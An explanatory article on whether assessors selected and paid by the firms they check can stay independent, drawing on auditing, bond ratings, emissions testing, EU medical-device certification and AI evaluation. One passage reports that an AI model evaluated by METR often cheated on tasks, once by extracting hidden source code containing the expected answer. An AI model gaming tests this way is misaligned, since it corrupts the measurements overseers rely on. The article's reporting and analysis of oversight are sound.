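# Independence of third-party assessors when the assessed firm selects them

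## What third-party assessors do and who appoints them

In a third-party assessment, an outside person or organization checks a firm's accounts, products or safety practices and reports a verdict that others rely on. An accounting firm audits a listed company, and investors read its opinion before buying shares. A private certification company examines a pacemaker, and hospitals across the European Union rely on its certificate when they use the device. In the United States, private organizations check imported food, children's products and workplace electrical equipment against federal rules. Outside researchers have begun similar assessments of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

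The assessor is the outside person or body that examines a firm. That firm is called the assessed firm, or the client if it also hires the assessor, as it usually does. In US federal third-party assessment programmes, firms generally contract with their assessors and pay them, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. An assessor that depends on a client for its next contract may hesitate to fail that client.

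### Why a firm's own statement is not enough

A firm knows its product better than any outsider, but it also gains from a favourable account of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers cannot fully anticipate the risks their systems pose to the outside world, and that the employees who judge those risks work under pressure to ship. That pressure can push a safety team to ask a narrower question or sign off early.

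An assessor sees a firm's confidential material and publishes only a conclusion. Publishing all the material would not be an adequate substitute, because many of the relevant details are trade secrets or would help an attacker, and most readers could not interpret them.

How an assessor interprets test results can greatly change the finding. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. An assessor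 with a stake in the answer could easily have picked the figure that suited it, but METR treated none of them as robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

ACUS accepts that self-assessment by the firm can be adequate in some areas. Where there is an outside check, ACUS says it should be more rigorous and independent the more harm a breach could do.

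### Why states use private assessors

According to ACUS, US agencies often use private assessors instead of their own inspectors mainly because agency budgets do not grow with the number of firms and products. Private assessors provide staff and specialist knowledge, can visit more often, and can work in the countries where products originate. Firms pay the fees, which saves taxpayers money, though ACUS warns that the fees burden small businesses. Firms can also benefit if approval comes sooner or one assessment satisfies several governments.

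Medical devices illustrate the scale of third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe and cites an estimate of two million kinds of device on the world market. For all but the lowest-risk devices, manufacturers must generally involve a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state has designated to certify products. Member states had designated 51 of them under the current device regulation by December 2025. There were very few when the regulation took effect, and a backlog of certifications formed. Private assessment therefore provides enough capacity only if an authority first licenses enough assessors.

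For AI, Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments would struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's speed. They add that private assessors keep power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models or hope to, which is a reason to read their case for private assessors with some care. As evidence on the other side, the paper reports that the British and American government AI institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues reject a purely private system and want private assessors to do the work while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligent assessments.

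ACUS similarly says that agencies delegate technical tasks but keep their legal authority, so they remain responsible for the outcome. Agencies therefore need enough staff to supervise the assessors, and ACUS tells them to account for that expense before deciding to use third parties.

### Independence, competence and access

*Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the field's international vocabulary and is published by the standards organisations ISO and IEC, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. An assessment is "third-party" when the assessor is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A check by the provider is "first-party", even if the provider brings in an outside consultant whom it controls. A check by a buyer or user is "second-party".

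These labels depend on control. A note in the standard distinguishes them from the parties to a contract, so an assessor that the firm chooses and pays can still qualify as a third party. Whether the power to choose, pay and replace an assessor amounts to control over its verdict is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

Auditors' codes of ethics distinguish two kinds of independence. An assessor is independent in fact if the assessed firm's interests do not influence the verdict, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that they do. Outsiders can rarely observe what influenced an assessor's judgment, so most rules address independence in appearance by restricting fees, other business and long relationships with the firm.

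METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the difference between independence in fact and independence in appearance. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR understood this as a check for confidential material, and reports that it changed no conclusions and softened no wording as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By METR's account, it remained independent in fact, but it appears less independent because readers have only that account to rely on.

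Competence is separate from independence, since an assessor with no ties to the firm may still not know how to test the product. Two official instruments, licences and accreditation, deal mainly with competence. A licence is official permission to act as an assessor, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions and revoke it. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is fit for a particular kind of work. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, which covers impartiality and consistent operation as well as competence. Neither instrument necessarily determines who hires the assessor.

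Access to information is separate from independence and competence, and getting it can make an assessor less independent. A firm's own engineers have access and competence but no independence. An academic who tests a public chatbot may have independence and competence, yet sees only what any customer sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of AI were in that position at the end of 2025. The few with more access had it through private contracts and the developer's goodwill. OpenAI, for example, let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers. An evaluator who wants the same access to the next model risks losing it by writing a harsh report, even if the developer isn't paying for the evaluation.

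### The six decisions

Anyone who sets up a regime of outside assessment settles six matters, by rule or by default.

1. Who licenses the assessor. The state can do it, or rely on a private accreditation body, or ask for no licence at all.
2. Who selects the assessor for a particular firm. The firm may choose freely or from a list, or a public authority may assign an assessor to it. ACUS mentions milder limits, such as a duty to disclose conflicts of interest or to change assessors after a set number of assessments.
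3. Who sets the fee and who pays it. These can be different people, and the difference matters: a firm that must pay an amount fixed by someone else cannot bargain with it.
4. Who can dismiss the assessor, and when. Declining to renew a contract has much the same effect as dismissal, so a fixed term protects an assessor least in its last year.
5. To whom the assessor reports. If the report goes only to the firm, a bad result may stay there. ACUS notes that agencies can require assessors to send results straight to them, and that they may need special rules to do so, because standard assessment terms often promise the client confidentiality.
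6. Who checks the assessor's work. An authority can re-examine a sample of assessments or buy approved products off the shelf and test them. ACUS treats suspension or removal from the programme as a key sanction.

The table outlines what four kinds of assessor do and who appoints them. An ODA unit is a group inside a US aviation company that does certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under an Organization Designation Authorization. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises US auditors. The last row describes METR's work for OpenAI; other AI evaluators work under different terms.

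| Assessor | Who licenses it | Who selects it | Who sets and pays the fee | Who can dismiss it, and when | To whom it reports | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US listed company | PCAOB, by registration | Audit committee of the client's board | Committee sets the amount; company pays | Audit committee, at any time | Audit committee; investors, through a published opinion | PCAOB, under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
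| EU notified body (medical devices) | Member state, by designation | Manufacturer | Notified body lists its fees; manufacturer pays | Manufacturer, by the terms of the contract | Manufacturer, with notice of certificates to authorities | National authority |
| ODA unit | FAA, by authorising the company | Company, from its own staff; FAA approves those in design work | Company, through salaries | Company, as employer; FAA can withdraw the authorisation at any time | Company management and FAA | FAA |
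| Outside evaluator of an AI model (METR) | Nobody | Developer, by offering access; METR can decline | No fee; donors fund METR | Developer, by withholding access to the next model | Developer, then the public after the developer's review | No public authority |

Lawmakers can take one of these decisions away from the firm and leave it the others, as US audit law does in several places. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* (2019) limits the company's choice of auditor to registered firms. According to PwC's *Audit committee responsibilities*, the audit committee, a small group within the board of directors, is directly responsible for the auditor's appointment, pay and retention. Another provision of the U.S. Code obliges the company to provide whatever funds the committee decides on. Management therefore cannot withhold money from an auditor who causes it trouble, but the company as a whole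 still can, because the committee is part of its board and the money comes from the company.

The PCAOB oversees auditors and is funded differently from them. When the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, appointed new PCAOB board members, it listed the board's tasks as registering audit firms, setting standards, inspecting and disciplining. The PCAOB's money comes mostly from a levy. For 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. No single company therefore funds the inspector of its auditor, but each company still pays its auditor directly.

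METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies whose models it tests. Developers therefore do not pay METR a fee, whereas US audit law still allows companies to pay their own auditors. But no authority licenses METR or inspects its work, and the developer still decides whether there will be an evaluation, what METR may see, and whether METR can publish findings based on confidential material.

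The ODA unit is the hardest of the four to call a third party. Its members work for the company whose aircraft or parts they certify, so on a plain reading of the ISO/IEC terms, their work is a first-party check done with a public authority's permission. Reforms have changed how these units are supervised more than who employs their members. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency set up the office in 2019, after Congress required it, to make oversight of such companies consistent, and in 2021 placed it directly under the agency's head of aviation safety.

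The last column gives little indication of how thorough each body's checks are. In the EU, each member state is currently responsible for monitoring the notified bodies it designated, but the European Commission wants its own experts and those of other member states to take part. In the United States, the PCAOB's 2026 budget is 9.4% below the previous year's, and Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, reported in June that the board's new chairman intended to revamp the inspection programme.

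## How appointment by the client can change a verdict

A firm that chooses, pays and can replace its assessor may get a better verdict than it deserves, even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat. One reason is that honest assessors differ in how strict they are, and firms prefer the lenient ones. Suppose that three out of ten honest assessors would pass a borderline product. If an authority picks the assessor at random, the product has a 30% chance of passing. If the manufacturer picks and knows how strict each assessor is, it can choose one of those three, and the product will pass.

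A client can also influence an assessor it has already hired. An assessor that fears losing the income may knowingly pass a firm that should fail, or its judgement may unintentionally shift towards the client's view. A heavy fine can deter an assessor that knows its report is false, but it does little to deter one that believes its report. It also does nothing to stop firms from seeking out the most lenient honest assessor.

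### What a client is worth to its assessor

The economist Linda DeAngelo gave the standard account of the financial incentive in 1981. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the business and its records work. Later audits cost less, but a rival would have to pay to learn the same things, so the sitting auditor can charge more than its costs without being undercut. Audit firms bidding for a new client foresee these profits, so they offer a first-year fee below cost, a practice known as low-balling, and expect to recover the loss later. If the client dismisses the auditor early, the auditor loses the remaining profits, so it has a reason to yield when the two disagree.

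In DeAngelo's account, the low first fee does no harm by itself, because the auditor has already taken that loss by the time a dispute arises, and only future profits can sway it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give way, but note that the findings are mixed.

DeAngelo also argued that large auditors should be harder to influence. If the public finds out that an auditor approved one client's false accounts, its signature loses value to its other clients, and some of them may leave. A large auditor has more expected profit to lose from those other clients, and any single client matters less to its income. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) similarly treats the spread of fee income over many clients as the main private incentive for good auditing.

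An invented example shows how the incentive works. A client pays its assessor $1.0m a year for work that costs $0.7m, so the assessor makes $0.3m a year. It expects to keep the client for eight more years. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth

$0.3m × (1 − 1.10⁻⁸) ÷ 0.10 ≈ $1.60m today.

The assessor now finds a serious fault. An adverse report would raise the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, and dismissal would cost the assessor $1.60m, so the expected cost of reporting the fault is 0.40 × $1.60m = $0.64m. A false pass has a 5% chance of being detected, with a $5m penalty if it is, so its expected cost is 0.05 × $5m = $0.25m. The false pass is cheaper as long as the chance of detection is below $0.64m ÷ $5m = 12.8%.

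The same calculation can include DeAngelo's point about size. If the assessor has 50 other clients of equal value and a tenth of them would leave after a scandal, detection costs another $8.0m, bringing the total to $13.0m. At a 5% chance of detection, the false pass has an expected cost of $0.65m, slightly more than the $0.64m it saves, so the honest report becomes cheaper.

The example leaves out conscience and the possibility of replacing a lost client, and it treats the assessor as one decision-maker. Moore and colleagues point out that an accounting firm may not need any particular client, but the career of the partner in charge of an account depends heavily on keeping it. The other 50 clients in the example may matter little to that partner.

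Regulators have tried to change each term of this calculation.

| Remedy | Term it changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Cuts the eight remaining years |
| Ban on selling other services to the client | Limits the yearly profit to the assessment fee |
| Appointment by an audit committee | Lowers the 40-point rise in the chance of dismissal, if the committee wants a strict auditor |
| Regulator assignment, as in South Korea | Brings the 40 points close to zero while the assignment lasts |
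| Pooled fee | Stops the client from raising or cutting the $1.0m |
| Inspection and back-checks | Raise the 5% chance of detection |
| Liability | Raises the $5m penalty |
| Revocable licence | Adds the profits from every client to the penalty |

A single change may not remove the incentive to issue a false pass. If rotation leaves the assessor only three more years, the client is worth about $0.75m and an adverse report costs the assessor $0.30m. A false pass is then still more profitable at a 5% chance of detection, but not at 6%. Ethical Systems' *Ameliorating Conflicts of Interest and Corruption in Auditing* describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that combined a fixed fee from a central pool with back-checks and extra pay for accuracy.

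### Bias without intent

The calculation describes an assessor who knows the pass is false. Moore and colleagues think such people are the exception. They argue that most professionals never notice the pressures that build up on them to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction.

In psychological research, people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, and professional auditors do this too. The form of an audit makes this bias worse, because the auditor approves or rejects accounts the client has drawn up, and people accept a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they would make one themselves.

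Audits also repeat every year. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice through in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor stays silent because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year both are hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but they do not document these steps at Andersen.

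The theory is difficult to test on real audits. An accountants' representative told the SEC in 2000 that auditors "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". An unbiased auditor and one unaware of their bias would both sincerely say this. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, therefore used experiments to compare people's public statements with their private judgements. Participants with a link to an interested party leaned towards that party in both, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. This match suggests that they believed what they said.

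If most bias arises this way, larger penalties will reduce it less than expected. An assessor who believes a report is true sees no chance that anyone will prove it false, and so multiplies the $5m in the calculation above by zero. Moore and colleagues favour making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, because a new auditor has no earlier decisions to defend. They also cite research in which people reasoned more self-critically when they had to justify themselves to a respected expert whose opinion they couldn't guess, but an auditor can easily guess a client's opinion of its own accounts.

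### Experiments on who hires the auditor

Moore and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire lowers the quality of audits. Researchers can rarely tell which real audit reports are false, but in a laboratory they can count independence violations directly. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets and found that moving the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations. This reduction increased the total economic gain in the markets. Nobody's career is at stake in such a market, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

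*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports similar results from practising auditors in China. Researchers sent out 110 questionnaires and got back 81. They varied whether a regulator designated the auditor and how high the risk of a lawsuit was, and found that designation made the auditors more independent. But the auditors were answering a questionnaire and had no real client to lose.

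Giving investors the power to appoint the assessor can also create bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports experiments in which participants' ratings leaned towards whatever suited the paying investor's position in the rated company. The bias was weaker when the company had sophisticated investors who would scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it suggests that anyone choosing a new payer should ask what verdict that payer wants.

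### A bond-rating agency changes its payer

In real markets, who pays for an assessment seldom changes while everything else stays the same. A change at Standard & Poor's (S&P), an agency that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, came close. In July 1974, it switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so Moody's ratings could serve as a benchmark.

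*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Before the switch, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain this, because it would have lifted both agencies' ratings.

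S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of one rating category. This lowered issuers' interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The rise was limited to bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues identified the second group by its lower credit quality. If S&P had relaxed its standards in general, ratings should also have risen for safer bonds and those with small fees.

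Alternatively, the new ratings could have been higher because they were better informed, since an issuer that hires the agency may also show it more confidential information. Some evidence supports this: agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting default after the change. The study by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that the payer affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the verdict became less accurate, because neither the old S&P ratings nor the Moody's ratings were a measure of the truth.

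### Vehicle emissions tests and nearby rivals

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits. The driver chooses the garage, and the state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can earn much more from repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing one common model, with a typical gross margin of 50%. It also found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Failing a car therefore puts years of future income at risk, as in DeAngelo's argument.

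Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, and counted how many competitors each garage had within 0.2 miles. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Since 93% of cars passed, that amounts to roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

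Areas with many garages might simply have better-kept cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked at garages that competition should not affect. Their data included 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These garages could not lose customers to rivals, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

A difference in the testing rules also helps distinguish cheating from better maintenance. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault data in a car's computer, but some of the computer's self-checks then show as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could still pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one, so cheating was easier on the older cars. An additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect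 on the newer ones. Better maintenance in busy areas is unlikely to explain this difference, because it would probably have helped the newer cars too.

New garages responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. Without competitors nearby, new garages were stricter than average, which suggests that they became lenient to win customers.

All these drivers chose and paid for their own tests, so the study isolates the effect of how easily a client can go elsewhere. One more garage within two city blocks has a small effect, but that doesn't capture the whole effect of customer choice, because a driver can also go to a garage a mile away. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which is easier to manipulate, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. New York's checks on garages didn't eliminate the problem. In 2010 officials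 made nearly 7,000 checks, some undercover and at least one for each garage, and they revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### Opinion shopping

A company is opinion shopping when it looks for an auditor who will give the verdict it wants. This is hard to detect because a company that gets a clean report after changing auditor may have recovered, and a failing company may shop around and still get a bad report.

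In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) predicted two verdicts for each US company, one from its current auditor and one from a new auditor, and found that companies tended to switch when the new auditor was likely to give a more favorable verdict. Lennox estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998, and that these dismissals came later in the reporting period than others. The method depends on how accurate the predictions are, since a current auditor may know of problems that the statistics miss.

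Later research suggests that opinion shopping survived the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened audit rules in 2002. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes data on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. These companies could still find an audit firm less likely to issue a warning, and shopping was associated with poorer audits and more reporting failures. A company can also shop by keeping its present auditor if that auditor is the most amenable one available, as the American Accounting Association (2019) noted in *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms*. A regulator who watches only for suspicious dismissals would miss such cases.

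Whether companies shop for opinions by changing audit firm or by changing the partner in charge seems to depend on the market. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing firm, but found no sign that they did so by changing partner. Earlier work in China had found successful shopping among partners. Competition also matters, as it does among garages. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that clients succeeded in shopping for clean audit verdicts on their internal safeguards against accounting errors, mainly where audit firms competed hard for business.

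### The case for letting the client choose

Firms have legitimate reasons to want a say in who assesses them. A firm often knows which assessors understand its business, and an assessor who stays learns more each year. Some apparent opinion shopping may therefore be a search for expertise. *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm received better opinions about their ability to stay in business. It concludes that these companies mostly wanted larger offices with relevant expertise that could bring better financial information to light. But an authority with enough knowledgeable staff could also match assessors to firms. Moore and colleagues also cite several older studies in which auditors' independence and decisions got worse as their relationship with the client lengthened.

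Firms also worry about their secrets and may show more to an assessor they trust. The improved default predictions after S&P's change fit this argument. A law can reduce the problem by requiring firms to open their records to an assigned assessor and the assessor to keep them confidential. Without such a law, a firm can refuse any assessor it dislikes, and outsiders may have to accept the firm's choice to get any assessment.

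Firms that choose their assessors can compare prices, and bidding for new clients keeps first-year fees low, but this doesn't protect the verdict from the client's influence. Companies shop for clean audit opinions most successfully where audit firms compete hardest on price. Fixing the price while leaving the choice to the client may be even worse. New York's garages couldn't discount inspections, so an easy pass was one of the few ways they could attract customers.

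Defenders of client choice can also point to reputation. A company that wants to raise money benefits from an auditor whom investors trust, and the auditor's other clients pay for that trust too. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) supports this view. Among companies in possible distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive, and larger clients in general showed less sign of room to manipulate their earnings. The opposite would be expected if large clients had used their fees to get lenient treatment. But the studies of auditor size that Moore and colleagues review are inconclusive, and senior management at Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms in the world, overruled its internal standards group when the group objected to Enron's accounting.

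Reputation can discipline an assessor only if the people who rely on its verdicts learn which ones were wrong. Bond investors eventually learn which companies defaulted, but the people who breathe a car's exhaust never learn which garage passed it. The driver chooses the garage and may prefer one with a reputation for leniency.

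## Licensing assessors while the manufacturer chooses: medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, public authorities license the notified bodies that certify medical devices, but each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. A scandal over breast implants in 2010 and an undercover test with a fictitious hip implant in 2012 showed that this system could fail badly. The EU responded by tightening licensing and inspecting factories more closely, but it still lets manufacturers choose their notified bodies.

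### How a device gets its certificate

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which replaced older directives and took effect in May 2021. A member state that wants to license notified bodies must appoint an authority to assess, designate and monitor them. Under Article 35, reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, that authority also monitors their subcontractors and subsidiaries. Each licence covers particular types of device. Certificates issued by a notified body are valid in every member state, so a Portuguese patient may depend on a body that the Slovak authority supervises.

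Suppose a company wants to sell a new hip implant. It collects quotations and then applies to "a notified body of its choice" (Article 53, in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*). The body's licence must cover such implants. The two sign a contract. The notified body then audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, buying, making and checking products. It also examines the technical file, which contains the design, the test results and the clinical evidence. The notified body mostly reads what the manufacturer has supplied and does not normally repeat the tests.

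For some of the riskiest devices, a panel of outside experts gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. Notified body staff who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to issue a certificate, which lasts at most five years. During that time the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, reviews its safety reports and approves important changes to the device. When the certificate runs out, the manufacturer can renew it or switch to another notified body.

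### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its technical file. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had worked for PIP since 1997. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, mostly by appointment. They checked the quality system but did not test finished implants or trace the silicone through the company's purchase records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had told staff to hide the industrial silicone from the auditors. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants by the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010.

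Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the firm would have discovered that PIP was using the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court added that the directive was meant to protect patients, but national law determined whether patients could claim damages from a notified body.

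National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017 but accepted in another PIP case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had neglected its duties. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The case is limited evidence about the effects of letting manufacturers choose their assessors. PIP deceived its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, and no court found that TÜV Rheinland had been lenient to keep a customer. An assessor assigned by a public authority could have made the same eight visits and missed the same fraud, because the law required so little. But an assessor that depends on its client has little reason to do more than the law requires, especially extra work that clients dislike, such as surprise visits and searches through invoices.

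### The fictitious hip implant

The undercover test in 2012 dealt more directly with manufacturers' choice of assessor. Reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph*, a British newspaper, posed as representatives of an invented manufacturer and approached notified bodies about a hip implant. Their file described a device much like a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled after it released metal debris into patients' bodies. A Slovak notified body was willing to approve the reporters' implant.

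A manufacturer needs only one notified body's certificate to sell a device throughout the EU, so a single willing body is a danger even though it doesn't prove that the others were lax. Even if 50 out of 51 notified bodies would reject a dangerous implant, a manufacturer that knows the exception can get it approved. When firms choose their assessors, patients' safety therefore depends on the most lenient one, and a licensing authority has to find and remove the worst assessors rather than raise the average standard.

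### What the 2017 regulation tightened

Regulation 2017/745 makes it harder for a lenient organisation to get a licence. A joint assessment team, normally one expert from the European Commission and two from other member states, now examines the applicant alongside the national authority, which no longer decides alone whether the applicant is fit. The outside experts matter because a national authority might be lenient with a local business whose certificates mostly affect patients in other countries.

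Impartiality rules bar a notified body from designing, making or selling the devices it assesses, and from advising their manufacturers on how to pass. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the results of assessments, but the organisation still earns more if its clients stay.

Several new rules make it harder for manufacturers to seek out a lenient assessor. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another notified body refused. If it withdraws an application before a decision, Article 53 requires the notified body to inform all the others through a shared electronic system, so a company that expects to fail can no longer start again elsewhere without the next body knowing.

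These rules apply only after a manufacturer has applied. Before then, it may ask several notified bodies for quotations, talk to their staff and learn from other companies which bodies are demanding. If it picks a lenient one at the start, it has no refusal or withdrawal to disclose.

The rules on factory visits are a response to PIP. At least once every five years, the notified body must visit unannounced and test a sample of the devices or of the production. A lead auditor may not normally take part in audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. This keeps one person from defending their earlier decisions indefinitely, a danger that Moore and colleagues described for financial auditors. The limit does not apply to the notified body, which can keep the client for as long as the client wants.

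### Fewer notified bodies and slower certificates

Notified bodies were scarce at first, while demand for them grew because the new requirements also applied to devices already on the market. To avoid device shortages, the EU postponed the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The European Commission describes the postponements as a short-term solution that left the underlying problems in place.

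The Commission's evaluation found that devices had become safer and performed better, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. Licensing a notified body took a long time and reduced the capacity available. National authorities supervised notified bodies in different ways, and the notified bodies applied the rules differently. Some innovative and niche devices became harder to get, which can harm patients as well as manufacturers.

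The scarcity of notified bodies may have made them more independent. A notified body with a long queue can easily replace a client that leaves, so a threat to leave carries little weight. None of the EU's documents describes this as a benefit, and waiting lists have serious drawbacks. If scarcity does have this effect, clients' influence could grow again as more notified bodies open and queues shorten. In New York, garages passed slightly more cars when they had more competitors nearby.

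The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) is meant to make the process more predictable without waiting for a change in the main law. A notified body gets 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to assess a technical file and 20 days to decide. In the most common procedure, the audit and the file assessment run at the same time, so the total is 170 days. The wait can be much longer because the clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions. The notified body can generally stop it four times in each of the two main stages.

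A notified body's quotation must now include the estimated overall cost, with typical amounts for later surveillance and unannounced audits. The body must also warn the client of any increase above 10%. If time runs out, it can't refuse a certificate for that reason alone and must continue until it reaches a decision. BSI's *Publication of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 Revision of Annex VII* (2026), a notice from a large notified body, gives 25 May 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

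Notified bodies must also publish reports on how long their assessments took and how actual costs compared with quotations. One stated purpose is to let manufacturers compare the bodies. This helps manufacturers find a fast or reliable service, but it also encourages notified bodies to compete for clients on service rather than strictness. A report on how often the devices each body certified later caused harm or left the market would let hospitals and patients compare the bodies too.

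### What the Commission wants to change

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider revision of Regulation 2017/745 and of the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. The proposal would strengthen supervision of notified bodies and have them check manufacturers less closely.

| Matter | Current rules | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of notified bodies | National authority monitors them; full reassessment every five years | Yearly review, with a joint team at least every second year; no full reassessment |
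| Fees | Each notified body sets its own and publishes a list | Compulsory discounts; Commission may set the level and structure of fees |
| Life of a certificate | At most five years | No maximum; periodic reviews according to risk |
| Regular audits of the manufacturer | At least once a year | Every two years where the absence of safety issues justifies it; remote audits possible |
| Unannounced audits | At least once every five years | Only for a specific cause |
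| Technical files of medium-risk devices | Sample of devices, with further files during surveillance | One representative device for a group, category or whole range; no systematic file checks during surveillance |

Joint teams currently take part mainly when a notified body seeks a licence or is due for reassessment. Under the proposal, they would return at least every two years. The Commission could also start a joint assessment when it had reasonable concerns about a notified body or thought a national investigation insufficient, according to *Proposed EU medtech laws seek more predictable and efficient notified body oversight* (2026), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This would make it harder for a national authority to protect a lenient notified body.

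The proposed change to unannounced audits goes in the opposite direction. An audit "for cause" requires somebody to have noticed a problem first. PIP hid its industrial silicone from auditors for years, and a notified body that trusted the paperwork would have seen no cause for a surprise visit. The proposed rule resembles the duty the Court of Justice found in the old directive, which required a notified body to investigate once it had evidence of a problem. Random visits are most useful before such evidence exists, because a manufacturer can never count on having weeks before the next one.

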